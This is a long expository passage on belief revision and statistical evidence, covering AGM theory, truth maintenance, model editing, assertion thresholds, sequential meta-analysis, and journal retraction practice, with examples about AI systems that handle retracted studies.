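Vacuity gives the wrong result for retractions. Fermé and Hansson (2018) give an example in *Criticism of the Model*. Valentina believes that her husband loves her and is unsure whether he is unfaithful. When she learns that he is, she stops believing that he loves her. Vacuity requires her to keep believing that he loves her, because infidelity does not logically contradict love.

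A retraction notice works like Valentina's discovery. Suppose a system believes that a supplement lowers blood pressure, and then reads that the journal has retracted the only trial. The retraction is logically compatible with the supplement working. So if the system had no view on whether the trial still stood, revision adds the notice and removes nothing, and the system goes on asserting that the supplement works. It would be no better to add a rule that the supplement does not work if the trial is retracted, because the system could then assert that the supplement does not work. The right change is a contraction, but AGM has no step that leads from reading the notice to deciding to contract.

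Camargo's general defence of the postulates is that they describe rational revision, so a real case that violates them shows only that the person was irrational. This defence works for cases where the person reasoned carelessly, but Valentina seems reasonable.

### Recovery and Cleopatra's son

Contraction has its own postulates, and the most disputed is recovery, *K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*. Under this postulate, an agent that gives up *p* and later accepts it again gets back everything it believed at the start. Recovery is meant to stop the agent from discarding too much.

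Fermé and Hansson describe a case where recovery seems right. You believe you have your latchkey, but you don't find it in your usual pocket, and for half a second you have no opinion about whether you have it. Then you find the key and return to your earlier beliefs. Small changes to the story can make recovery fail. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* describes someone who expected to have enough money for the cinema, realises that their wallet is at home, and then discovers a twenty in a pocket. They recover the belief that they have enough money, but should not recover the belief that they have their wallet.

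Sven Ove Hansson's best-known counterexample to recovery concerns Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend then tells her that the book is a historical novel, so she gives up even the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. She should now believe only this, but recovery requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter.

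The belief in a son returns because the contraction keeps a related belief. While the reader believed in the son, her belief set also contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". AGM contraction removes only what it must, and it keeps this conditional because the conditional cannot restore the belief in a child. Once the reader accepts that Cleopatra had a child, it follows that Cleopatra had a son, even though the reader's only reason for believing the conditional was the novel.

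A retracted paper could have the same effect. Suppose it reported that the supplement lowers blood pressure by 12 points and works best in women over sixty. After the retraction, the system gives up the belief that the supplement works at all. A year later, a sound trial finds some benefit. If recovery holds, the system goes back to asserting the 12 points and the advantage for older women, although only the retracted paper supports them.

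Another counterexample shows how recovery could damage a person's reputation. Suppose I believe that George is a mass murderer, and therefore that he is a criminal. I then receive information that makes me give up the belief that he is a criminal, so I also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Later I learn that he is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal. Under recovery, I must then believe again that he is a mass murderer.

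Makinson replied that such examples depend on one belief being held only because of another. A belief set doesn't record those reasons, and he argued that recovery is acceptable for a "naked" theory, one without recorded reasons. Hansson answered that real beliefs always come with reasons. He added that if beliefs without reasons provide no convincing counterexamples to recovery, they provide no convincing examples in its favour either.

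*Recovery recovered* (Glaister, 2000) argues instead that the examples misdescribe what the person gives up. If *s* is "she had a son" and *d* is "she had a daughter", the person should give up *s* ∨ *d*, *s* ∨ ¬*d* and ¬*s* ∨ *d* together, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The second is logically equivalent to "if she had a child, she had a son", and the third to "if she had a child, she had a daughter". These two conditionals are exactly the leftover beliefs that caused the trouble, and on this account the person no longer holds them.

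In his review of *Recovery recovered*, Makinson suggested that the two defences may have common ground. When we say we are dropping a belief, the context may show that we also mean to drop everything that depends on it. *Recovery and epistemic residue* examines both defences and concludes that recovery is reasonable for belief sets only as a useful over-simplification.

Neither defence is much help to a system that has to deal with retracted papers. Makinson's applies only where nobody has recorded the reasons for beliefs, and Glaister's requires the system to identify which further sentences to remove. The system could do this if it could trace which of its beliefs came from a retracted paper.

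### Keeping the reasons

One remedy is to store only the beliefs that the agent holds independently, called a belief base, and to derive everything else when needed. This gives the right result in Cleopatra's case. The reader's base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter". Each implies that she had a child, so to give up that belief the reader must remove both. When the reliable source reports that she had a child, the reader adds only that sentence and does not regain the other two.

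Two agents can have the same beliefs but different bases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. They give the same answers about the party and Ms Smith until both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe then still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to. Similarly, an AI system's current answers may not show a tester how the system should change them later.

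Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, a program he described in 1979, explicitly records its reasons for each belief. Each statement is a node with a list of justifications, and each justification names the nodes it relies on. A node is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" if none does. For each node that is in, the program records one valid justification as its current support. This support cannot be circular, so two statements cannot keep each other in.

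Suppose a system believes that a supplement lowers blood pressure. Two independent trials, A and B, support this belief, and the system currently bases it on A. From this belief, the system has concluded that a patient leaflet may recommend the supplement. The journal then retracts trial A.

1. The program labels trial A out.
2. It finds every statement whose current support depends on trial A, which means the claim about blood pressure and the conclusion about the leaflet. It suspends their labels and leaves trial B alone.
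3. It checks the blood-pressure claim's other justifications. Trial B is in and does not itself depend on the claim, so the claim is in again, now with trial B as its support.
4. The leaflet's justification holds once more, so that conclusion is in too.

The system still makes the same claim but would now cite trial B. If the journal retracts trial B as well, the program finds no other justification and labels both the claim and the leaflet "out". "Out" means that the system has no current reason to believe a statement, not that the statement is false. "The supplement does not lower blood pressure" is a separate node and needs its own justification.

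Doyle's justifications can also require that the system not believe some other claim. The system might accept trial A because a journal published it and the system has no record of a retraction notice. When a notice arrives, the system stops accepting trial A, even though the notice doesn't contradict anything the system believes. AGM revision lacks this step from notice to withdrawal.

The program also restores old beliefs when it should. If the reader's friend was mistaken and the book about Cleopatra is a genuine history, the program restores the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, because it has kept their justifications. If a different source reports only that she had a child, the program doesn't restore them, because the original reason for them is still missing.

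Almeida and Casals see these systems as perhaps the most direct link between early programming practice and the later logic. The logic of belief bases has a counterpart called the kernel, a set of beliefs that implies a given claim but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. If two trials are each enough to establish the claim, there are two kernels, and the agent must remove at least one belief from each to give up the claim.

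The method depends on an accurate record of reasons. If trials A and B used the same faulty data but the system lists them as independent, it will wrongly keep the claim after the first retraction. The labels also don't reflect the strength of evidence, so a claim that loses four of its five supporting trials is still labeled "in". A language model's weights keep no record of reasons, so developers who want an agent's memory to trace dependencies have to build one outside the model.

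### When the world changes instead

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon studied how revision differs from update, which adjusts beliefs to a change in the world. In the standard example, an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells the agent that there is a book on the table, the agent should revise its beliefs and conclude that there is no magazine. If someone reports that a book has since been put there, the agent should update its beliefs without drawing that conclusion, because the magazine may have been there all along.

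AGM revision gets the second case wrong. "There is a book on the table" contradicts nothing the agent believes, so under the Vacuity postulate the agent adds it to its old belief that only one of the two, the book or the magazine, is there, and concludes that the magazine is not on the table.

Katsuno and Mendelzon solve this by attaching a time to each sentence. The agent originally believes that exactly one of the two items was on the table at time *t*₁. In a revision it adds "book at *t*₁", which rules out a magazine at *t*₁, while in an update it adds "book at *t*₂", which leaves open which item was there at *t*₁.

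A chatbot can easily make the same mistake with business information. Suppose a help page lists phone support or live chat for each plan, never both, and the chatbot has no record of which one the basic plan has. It then reads that the company added phone support to that plan in June. If it treats this news as revision, it will tell customers that the plan has no live chat, although the company may have added phone support to a plan that already had live chat.

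The time index also explains why a dated verdict can stand after an inauguration but not after a decisive trial. The inauguration requires an update, which concerns a later time than the verdict, whereas the trial requires a revision, which concerns the same time. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo added explicit times to a model of legislation so that it could represent retroactive laws, which change today what the rules were last year.

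### Changing one's mind more than once

The original AGM model covers a single change. As Fermé and Hansson explain, a contraction leaves the agent with new beliefs but no new method for choosing what to give up next time. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates for repeated revision in 1997. In each of them the agent learns *p* first and *q* second:

- If *q* implies *p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* = *K* ∗ *q*. Learning *p* first makes no difference.
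- If *q* implies ¬*p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* = *K* ∗ *q*. The agent ends up as if it had never heard *p*.
- If *K* ∗ *q* implies *p*, so does (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q*. If *q* alone would lead the agent to believe *p*, then learning *p* beforehand cannot prevent that.
- If *K* ∗ *q* does not imply ¬*p*, neither does (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q*. If *q* alone would not make the agent reject *p*, then it does not do so after the agent has learned *p*.

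The rule about contradictory information can make a system give up too much. Suppose a system reads a review and accepts, as one sentence, that a drug lowers blood pressure and does not disturb sleep. A later trial shows that the drug does not lower blood pressure. This contradicts the combined sentence, so the rule requires the system to believe what it would have believed without the review, and it may lose the finding about sleep. If the system had stored the two findings separately, the rule would not have forced it to give up the finding about sleep.

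A defender could say that the example applies the theory carelessly. In *When is an example a counterexample?*, Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) make that reply to a supposed counterexample to one postulate of repeated revision, arguing that it doesn't apply the theory in enough detail. The reply is fair for the review, but it means someone must divide documents into separate claims before the logic can work properly.

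Making the smallest possible change each time also has a drawback, because an agent that does so may never learn some things that it could have learned from the same evidence by making larger changes. Suppose an agent ranks every possible state of the world by plausibility. When it learns *p*, lexicographic revision moves every state in which *p* is true above every state in which *p* is false, while minimal revision promotes only the most plausible states in which *p* is true. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, reports a result by Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets that, under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision can eventually reach the truth wherever any learning method can, but minimal revision in general cannot.

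### Whether to accept new information at all

The Success postulate requires the agent to accept whatever it has just learned. Charles Cross and Richmond Thomason, quoted by Fermé and Hansson, object that such a rule "seems to place an inordinate value on novelty". The agent trusts each new input completely, but the next input can overturn it as easily as any other belief.

This makes the order of reading matter. An agent that reads "the drug helps" and then "the drug does not help" ends by denying that the drug helps, but it would end by asserting it if it read them in reverse. Search engines do not generally return documents in the order researchers produced the evidence, so the verdict of a system that followed Success document by document could depend on the search ranking. Logicians have also studied merging, in which the agent treats conflicting bodies of information equally and combines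 them selectively.

Other operations let an agent refuse new information. In credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts an input only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences. Makinson's screened revision protects a core of beliefs and rejects anything inconsistent with that core. In selective revision, the agent may accept part of the input. For example, given "the drug helps all patients", it might accept only that the drug helps some.

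These operations can protect a system from accepting a false web page, but they can also protect its outdated beliefs. If the core includes the name of last year's president, the system will reject the news that a new one has been inaugurated. Rejecting a report leaves the old belief unchanged, so the system can keep asserting it without qualification. A credible report that the system cannot yet confirm is often a reason to qualify the old claim, but qualification is hard to represent when a belief is either in the set or not.

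### Editing a model's weights

Researchers have tried to give language models new facts through model editing, which adjusts some of a model's weights until it gives a chosen answer to a chosen prompt. They often describe the aim in terms borrowed from belief revision, saying that the model should learn the new fact and remain consistent. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this aim is badly underspecified and sets out twelve open problems.

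Some of these concern what the edited model ought to believe. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should conclude that both are American, both Canadian, or both something else. The right conclusion can also depend on the model's other beliefs, as it did for Abe and Bob. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing work that had checked those beliefs.

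The editing method also usually receives only a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in", and an answer, such as "London", with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. Without a date, this input doesn't distinguish revision from update. If a developer changes the answer to "Beyoncé's latest album is", the edit doesn't show whether the old answer was always wrong or she has released another album.

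Hase and colleagues also describe a conflict over Success. Developers want a model to accept any correction from a trusted source, however surprising, but also to resist false claims from users. Tests of editing did not distinguish these goals. Most tests also changed true answers to false ones, although the practical purpose of editing is to fix errors.

The remaining problems concern whether a language model has beliefs to revise. It may instead simulate the many people who wrote its training text, or store what they wrote as a database does. Hase and colleagues say that if it is a database, its developers are responsible for keeping it consistent. Even if the model has beliefs, training on fixed text does not obviously teach it how to revise them, so there is little reason to expect a few more steps of similar training to do so. As a sign to the contrary, they mention that models sometimes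 learn more from sources that have proved informative.

To measure the problem, they trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on artificial sentences about people and things from the public database Wikidata. They built in connections between facts, so that where someone studied affected their likely occupation. This let them use probability theory to calculate what an ideal reasoner should believe after an edit, and compare the model with that standard in 5,000 test cases. When they changed where one woman had studied, the ideal reasoner's best guess about her occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's did not.

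Across all the edits, the model gave the new answer to the edited prompt almost every time, and its answers about other people and things barely changed. But when an edit should also have changed a related answer, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. It also often failed to accept a sentence stating that the new fact was true.

Hase and colleagues tested one editing method on one small model and acknowledge that a larger model might do better. They also chose one of several possible ideal reasoners. The 1% figure therefore gives little idea of how today's commercial models would perform. The conceptual argument doesn't depend on that figure, because a larger model would still need a standard for what it should believe after an edit.

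Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad went further in 2023, arguing that developers should not treat language models as editable stores of knowledge. They suggested alternatives such as updating the documents a system retrieves. Hase and colleagues recognise the difficulties but think editing is necessary, because developers need to be able to control what a model believes.

Aravanis is more hopeful about how learning relates to logic, though he is not replying to Hase and colleagues. He studies simple neural networks whose inputs and outputs are all zeros and ones, so what a network has learned can be written as sets of logical sentences. These sets change step by step as training adjusts the weights, and he shows that operations satisfying Darwiche and Pearl's postulates can model the changes. This counts against the idea that weight changes and rational revision have nothing in common. But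 a model of how a network's beliefs changed does not show a developer which beliefs should have changed, and nobody can yet write what a large language model has learned as sets of logical sentences.

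## Statistical theory: how much evidence is enough to assert or withdraw

Neither AGM nor Doyle's program measures how strong the evidence for a claim is. To work out how much support a claim can lose before a system should stop asserting it, we need probabilities and a rule for how high they have to be.

### A threshold for asserting

Suppose a system can either assert a claim or say nothing. Asserting it gains *b* if the claim is true and costs *c* if it is false, while silence gains and costs nothing. If the claim has probability *p*, the expected value of asserting it is

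*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

which is greater than zero when

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

If a false answer does as much harm as a true one does good, the system should answer only when the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. This threshold rises to 80% if a false answer does four times as much harm, and to 95% if it does nineteen times as much. Silence can also do harm, for instance when a user has to decide tonight. If a true answer does good *b*, a false one does harm *c*, and silence does harm *s*, the threshold falls from *c*/(*b* + *c*) to (*c* − *s*)/(*b* + *c*).

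*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes grading models by this rule, with instructions to answer only if they are more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With those values for *b* and *c*, the threshold is exactly *t*. If *t* is 90%, for example, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

Without such instructions, a model's threshold can be low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B became more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. By the formula, that threshold would make sense only if a wrong answer did less than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer did good.

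Training can change this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trained a single model to answer or abstain according to a target that the user states. The target applies to the model's average accuracy over all the questions it answers, which is a weaker requirement than a threshold for each answer. A model with a 99% chance of being right on nine questions and a 60% chance on a tenth meets a 95% target on average, but a 95% threshold for each answer would rule out the tenth.

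Williamson's example of a lottery ticket with a 99.95% chance of losing suggests that no probability threshold is sufficient for a flat assertion. It is safer to treat the formula as a minimum requirement, because assertions that don't meet it do more harm than good on average.

### Who decides what a mistake costs

We can estimate *p* from the evidence, but not *b* or *c*. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and they disagree about who should weigh it. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argued that scientists cannot avoid weighing it. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of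 a toxic ingredient, but we could accept less certainty that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to others. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A physician is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a veterinarian is deciding whether to give it to a pet monkey. The probability may be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so a single verdict of "accept" or "reject" cannot serve both. Applying the child's standard to everyone would lead the veterinarian to withhold a vaccine that was safe enough for the monkey. If both receive the probability, each can apply their own threshold.

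Rudner had anticipated this move, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that his view looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation.

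*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives two further reasons why reporting a probability doesn't remove the scientist's responsibility. People treat what scientists say as authoritative, so scientists should consider the foreseeable harm of being wrong. Scientists also take risks long before they have a final number, when they choose a method, decide whether a piece of data is sound, or set the significance level. In a given toxicology test, a laxer significance level misses fewer real hazards but raises more false alarms. A reader who sees only the final probability cannot undo those choices.

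Douglas seems right about where the judgments enter, but Jeffrey's advice is still useful for a chatbot. Jeffrey mentioned another solution, in which the scientist decides separately for each use. A journal article can't be tailored to each reader's use, but a chatbot usually has one user, who may have said what the answer is for. It could reasonably give a flat answer to someone writing a pub quiz and a probability to someone choosing a dose. A stored verdict that many people will read is more like the journal article, so the probability should be stored with it. All of this assumes the system can estimate the probability well, since a badly wrong number helps neither the physician nor the veterinarian.

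### Three studies and what happens when they go

Take the claim that a supplement lowers blood pressure, and suppose that before any studies the odds are even. Three independent studies then support it. The strength of each is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the study's result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Let the ratios be 4, 3 and 2. Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting odds by each in turn:

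1 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 24

The odds are now 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. If a journal retracts the first study because its data are unreliable, the system should remove that study's factor of 4, which leaves odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. Removing the second study as well leaves 2 to 1, or 67%, and removing the third returns the odds to even.

Removing favourable studies in this way cannot lower the odds below where they started. To say with 95% confidence that the supplement does not work, the system needs odds of 19 to 1 against the claim. Even with all three studies removed, it would need a new result that is 19 times as probable if the supplement does not work as if it does. With all three still standing, the new result would have to be 456 times as probable.

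A system also has to store the separate ratios, just as an agent in the previous section needed its belief base. If it stores only "96%", it won't have the factor of 4 that it needs to divide by when the retraction arrives.

The philosopher John Pollock described two kinds of evidence against a conclusion. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If a reliable friend says the wall is white, you have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion is false. If she says instead that a red lamp is shining on it, you have an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but you can no longer conclude that from how it looks.

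A rebutting defeater, such as a contrary trial, multiplies the odds by a ratio below 1, while an undercutting defeater, such as a retraction for unreliable data, moves an existing ratio towards 1. A journal's expression of concern, a notice that doubts about a paper are credible but unresolved, is a partial undercutter. If it halves the first study's ratio from 4 to 2, the odds fall from 24:1 to 12:1, a probability of 92%.

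Removing one factor and leaving the rest unchanged assumes that the other studies do not share the fault. If the same team ran the second study, evidence that the team fabricated the first would be a reason to reduce both ratios.

### Copies of the same evidence

Suppose the second study turns out to be a reanalysis of the first one's data that adds no new information. The system should never have counted the second study's ratio of 3, and the odds were never above 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. A system with a 95% threshold therefore had no right to assert the claim, even before any retraction. When the journal retracts the first study, the system would calculate odds of 6 to 1 instead of the correct 2 to 1, because it would still count the reanalysis of the retracted data.

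When a second report depends on the first, its likelihood ratio is how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false, given the first report. A website that copies press releases will carry the story either way, so its ratio is 1. If the odds start even and ten websites repeat a study whose ratio is 4, the odds rise only to 4 to 1. A system that multiplied by 4 for each website would put them above a million to 1.

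Search makes it easy to count the same evidence more than once, because ten results for the same question may all be based on one paper. Their agreement is good evidence that the paper made the claim, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence that the claim is true.

### Separate thresholds for asserting and withdrawing

With a single threshold of 95%, small studies can make a system repeatedly assert and withdraw the same claim. If the odds in favour of the claim are 24 to 1 (96%) and a weak contrary study multiplies them by 0.7, the probability falls to 94% and the system withdraws the claim. If a weak favourable study then multiplies the odds by 1.5, the probability returns to 96% and the system asserts the claim again, so users would receive two notices even though the probability had barely changed.

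One remedy is to assert at 95% but withdraw only below 80%:

| Studies that count | Odds | Probability | If the system has not asserted the claim | If it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 24 to 1 | 96% | Assert | Keep |
| First and third | 8 to 1 | 89% | Wait | Keep |
| Second and third | 6 to 1 | 86% | Wait | Keep |
| Third only | 2 to 1 | 67% | Wait | Withdraw |

The earlier formula can justify this gap if withdrawing a claim has drawbacks of its own, such as the work of reaching readers and the confusion a notice causes. Let *w* be the size of these drawbacks. The system should then keep a claim as long as *p* is above (*c* − *w*)/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 1, *c* = 19 and *w* = 3, the threshold is 95% for asserting a claim and 80% for keeping it. A developer who chooses 80% therefore treats the drawbacks of a withdrawal as three times as large as the benefit of a true assertion.

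The drawback of the gap is that, between 80% and 95%, a system's answer depends on its history. Two systems with the same evidence can give different answers because one of them assessed the claim before the retraction. And someone who asks for the first time at 86% has no earlier answer to withdraw, so *w* doesn't apply to them. It would be better to use the lower threshold only to decide whether to recall old answers, and to tell new users that the supplement "probably" works. The gap also shouldn't apply to claims asserted because of a miscalculation. If the system reached 96% by counting a reanalysis as a separate study, the claim never met the standard for asserting it, so the system should withdraw it even at 89%.

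Statisticians have used two boundaries for a related purpose since the 1940s. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* describes Abraham Wald's test, in which an experiment continues as long as its results lie in a "zone of indifference" between two hypotheses. If the true effect also lies between the two hypotheses, the experiment may never end. Similarly, a claim can stay between 80% and 95% for years.

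### Looking again and again

Researchers often use a significance test instead of calculating the probability that a claim is true. The test calculates how often a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur if the treatment did nothing. At the 5% level, a single test of a useless treatment gives a false positive one time in twenty. A system that repeats the test every time the record grows has more chances to be wrong. With five equally spaced tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. It would be 23% if each test used only new data, but it is lower because each test includes the earlier results.

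The chance of a false positive rises with each additional look at the data. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, report McPherson's figure of nearly 20% for ten looks. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is eventually certain. The danger is greatest for a system that asserts a claim at the first significant result and then stops checking.

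Sequential boundaries correct for this by making each look stricter. Stuart Pocock's boundary uses the same strict level at every look. McPherson calculated, for example, that ten tests at the 1.07% level keep the overall error at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is extremely strict at first and relaxes almost to the ordinary level by the last look, so only an overwhelming result can stop a trial early. Sequential boundaries can add little to the maximum sample size. In simulations for *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, one interim look with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries raised it from 500 to at most 519.

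These boundaries suit a single trial, whose organisers can plan the number of looks and patients, but nobody plans the whole literature on a supplement. Researchers also decide whether to run another trial after seeing the earlier ones. *Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2019) describes the bias this causes. A falsely positive first trial attracts follow-up studies, and a later meta-analysis pools its results with theirs. If the first trial is falsely negative, research may end before anyone finds the mistake. This bias can arise even when no one hides any data. Chatbots may face a similar problem, because people tend to ask about a drug when a striking result has put it in the news.

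E-values allow for unplanned looks at the data. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the treatment does nothing. If you stake £1 against the hypothesis that the treatment does nothing, in a series of fair bets, and reinvest whatever you have, your running total in pounds is an e-value. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that your total ever reaches £20 is at most one in twenty, however long you play. A system that waits for an e-value of 20 before asserting an effect therefore keeps its false positive rate at or below 5%, even if it checks every day.

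A likelihood ratio that compares a definite effect with no effect is an e-value. If the three studies' ratios are of this kind, their product of 24 passes the test, but the 6 that remains after the retraction does not. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the product remains valid even if researchers look at earlier results before deciding whether to run another study and how to design it. It also cautions that studies rarely test exactly the same claim, because their patients and outcomes differ.

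ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis*, apply the same idea to confidence intervals. An ordinary 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, and theirs extends about three. In seven trials of whether the tuberculosis vaccine BCG protected health workers from COVID-19, the pooled hazard ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no difference in infection rates. The wider interval ran from 0.76 to 1.27, whereas an ordinary one would have run from about 0.83 to 1.16. The benefit was that the collaboration could look whenever it liked. It concluded by the end of 2020, before any of the trials had finished, that BCG had no clinically relevant benefit.

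Wider intervals also miss more real effects, with no benefit in return when nobody will update the analysis. Ordinary intervals were valid for the five mpox trials that ter Schure and colleagues describe, because the trials began independently of each other's results and no further trials were likely.

Bayesian probabilities need no separate correction for repeated looks at the evidence if the starting odds and the likelihood ratios are right. A system that has to estimate both from published abstracts could easily get them wrong, and ter Schure and colleagues warn that convenient default starting assumptions do not guarantee the error rate.

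### Streptokinase and magnesium

Checking the record too rarely also has drawbacks. Between 1959 and 1988, researchers ran 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in heart-attack patients. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) pooled the results again after each trial, a method called cumulative meta-analysis. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled results showed a statistically significant reduction in deaths. The odds ratio was 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.92, where 1 would mean no effect. Another 25 trials with 34,542 patients did little except narrow the interval.

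Elliott Antman and colleagues compared this record with the recommendations in textbooks and review articles of the time. *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* (Rennie and Chalmers, 2009) recounts their finding that, after the evidence became sufficient, it took 13 years for more than half the experts to recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for specific uses. In 1987 the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still said that the drugs' benefit was not established. A language model trained on the medical books of the early 1980s would have learned the experts' doubts, because the books discussed the treatment without pooling the trials.

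The 1973 date is questionable, however, because it comes from testing the accumulating data repeatedly without correcting for the repetition. Widening the interval to three standard errors on each side gives roughly 0.53 to 1.04, which includes 1, the value for no effect, so eight trials were not quite enough by that stricter standard. But *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) reports that the result passed the much stricter 0.1% level in 1977, after 15 trials. Waiting until then would have delayed the claim by about four years, and the evidence would still have been sufficient about a decade before doctors widely recommended the treatment.

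The early evidence for magnesium, by contrast, was misleading. By 1990, seven small trials in heart-attack patients had shown a substantial fall in deaths, also significant at the 0.1% level, and in 1993 an updated meta-analysis led to calls for doctors to adopt it without further delay. ISIS-4, a very large trial, then found no benefit. Using a three-standard-error interval would not have prevented this false positive, because a result significant at the 0.1% level is more than three standard errors from no effect. The exact method widens the interval further for small samples, which might have helped.

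Chance probably does not fully explain the magnesium results. If researchers published encouraging small trials but not disappointing ones, the pooled estimate would be wrong even after careful correction for repeated looks at the data. A system that counted only trials and significance levels could not have distinguished the evidence for magnesium from the evidence for streptokinase in 1990. It would also have needed to consider the size of the trials and whether others were missing, and to use smaller likelihood ratios when some might be missing.

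### Rules for keeping a review current

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health treatments, has had to turn these ideas into working rules. *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024), a chapter of its handbook, cites a study of 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005. The median time before a review needed updating was 5.5 years, but 23% were out of date within two years and 7% already were on the day of publication, so no single expiry date would have suited all 100.

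Under the handbook's decision procedure, a review team first checks whether the question still matters to anyone and whether the old review was sound. The team then checks whether there are new studies, information or methods, and whether including them would be likely to change the findings. Some teams keep a living systematic review, for which they might search every month and quickly add what they find. Cumpston and Flemyng recommend this for important questions on which new evidence appears often and is likely to change the answer. A living review takes considerable resources, so an AI system that maintained thousands of verdicts would also have to choose which ones to check most often.

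An update also covers studies already in the review. Reviewers should search for corrections and retractions, and look into the reasons for each retraction. If a study's data appear wrong or fabricated, they should remove the data from the analysis, report the decision, and check the same researchers' other studies for similar problems. Researchers have measured how often such removals change a review's conclusion.

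The timing of an analysis can also bias it. In *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis*, Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026) advise teams who plan a meta-analysis before the trials report to decide then what will trigger it. Ideally, the teams should specify both how much data they need and which trials they will wait for, because trials that report early, or stop early for benefit, can make a treatment look better than it is. The warning also applies to living reviews. A comparable rule for an AI system would be to re-examine a verdict on a set schedule or when named trials report, not only after a dramatic headline.

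Cochrane and ter Schure's group disagree about whether to correct for repeated looks at the data. Cochrane's handbook discourages formal sequential methods for updated meta-analyses unless researchers planned the studies together as a series. That advice is easier to defend when a review only estimates an effect and leaves the decision to its readers, the division of labour Jeffrey wanted. A system that says "the drug works" as soon as the interval excludes zero effect has made the decision itself, so it needs the correction.

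Even if a search finds nothing new, the handbook tells reviewers to publish the update so that readers know how current the review is. A system can apply the same rule to a stored verdict by giving the dates it was last checked and last changed. Readers can then distinguish a 2023 verdict that the system checked last week from one that nobody has checked since 2023.

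## Institutional practice: how science corrects and retracts its publications

Review teams that follow Cochrane's advice to look for retractions depend on journals to issue them and on databases to pass them on. Editors take many of their rules from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation for journals and publishers. In 2025 COPE published new retraction guidelines and, for the first time, separate guidance on expressions of concern. Its executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, acknowledges in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that COPE cannot enforce either document the way a regulator would.

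### Four kinds of notice

The criteria for corrections, expressions of concern and retractions in the table below come from Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, in which Kristin Inman, an ethics manager at the American Physiological Society, based them on COPE's guidance. The entry on removals follows *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), the US National Information Standards Organization's recommendations on how publishers should announce these decisions.

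| Notice | When a journal issues it | What happens to the article |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small error does not affect the conclusions | It stays in use with the error fixed |
| Expression of concern | Doubts are serious and credible, but the evidence is inconclusive | It stays online with a link to the notice |
| Retraction | There is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, or of misconduct such as plagiarism | It stays readable but carries a prominent mark |
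| Removal | Leaving the text online would break the law or put people at risk | The text goes, but the title, authors and other details remain |

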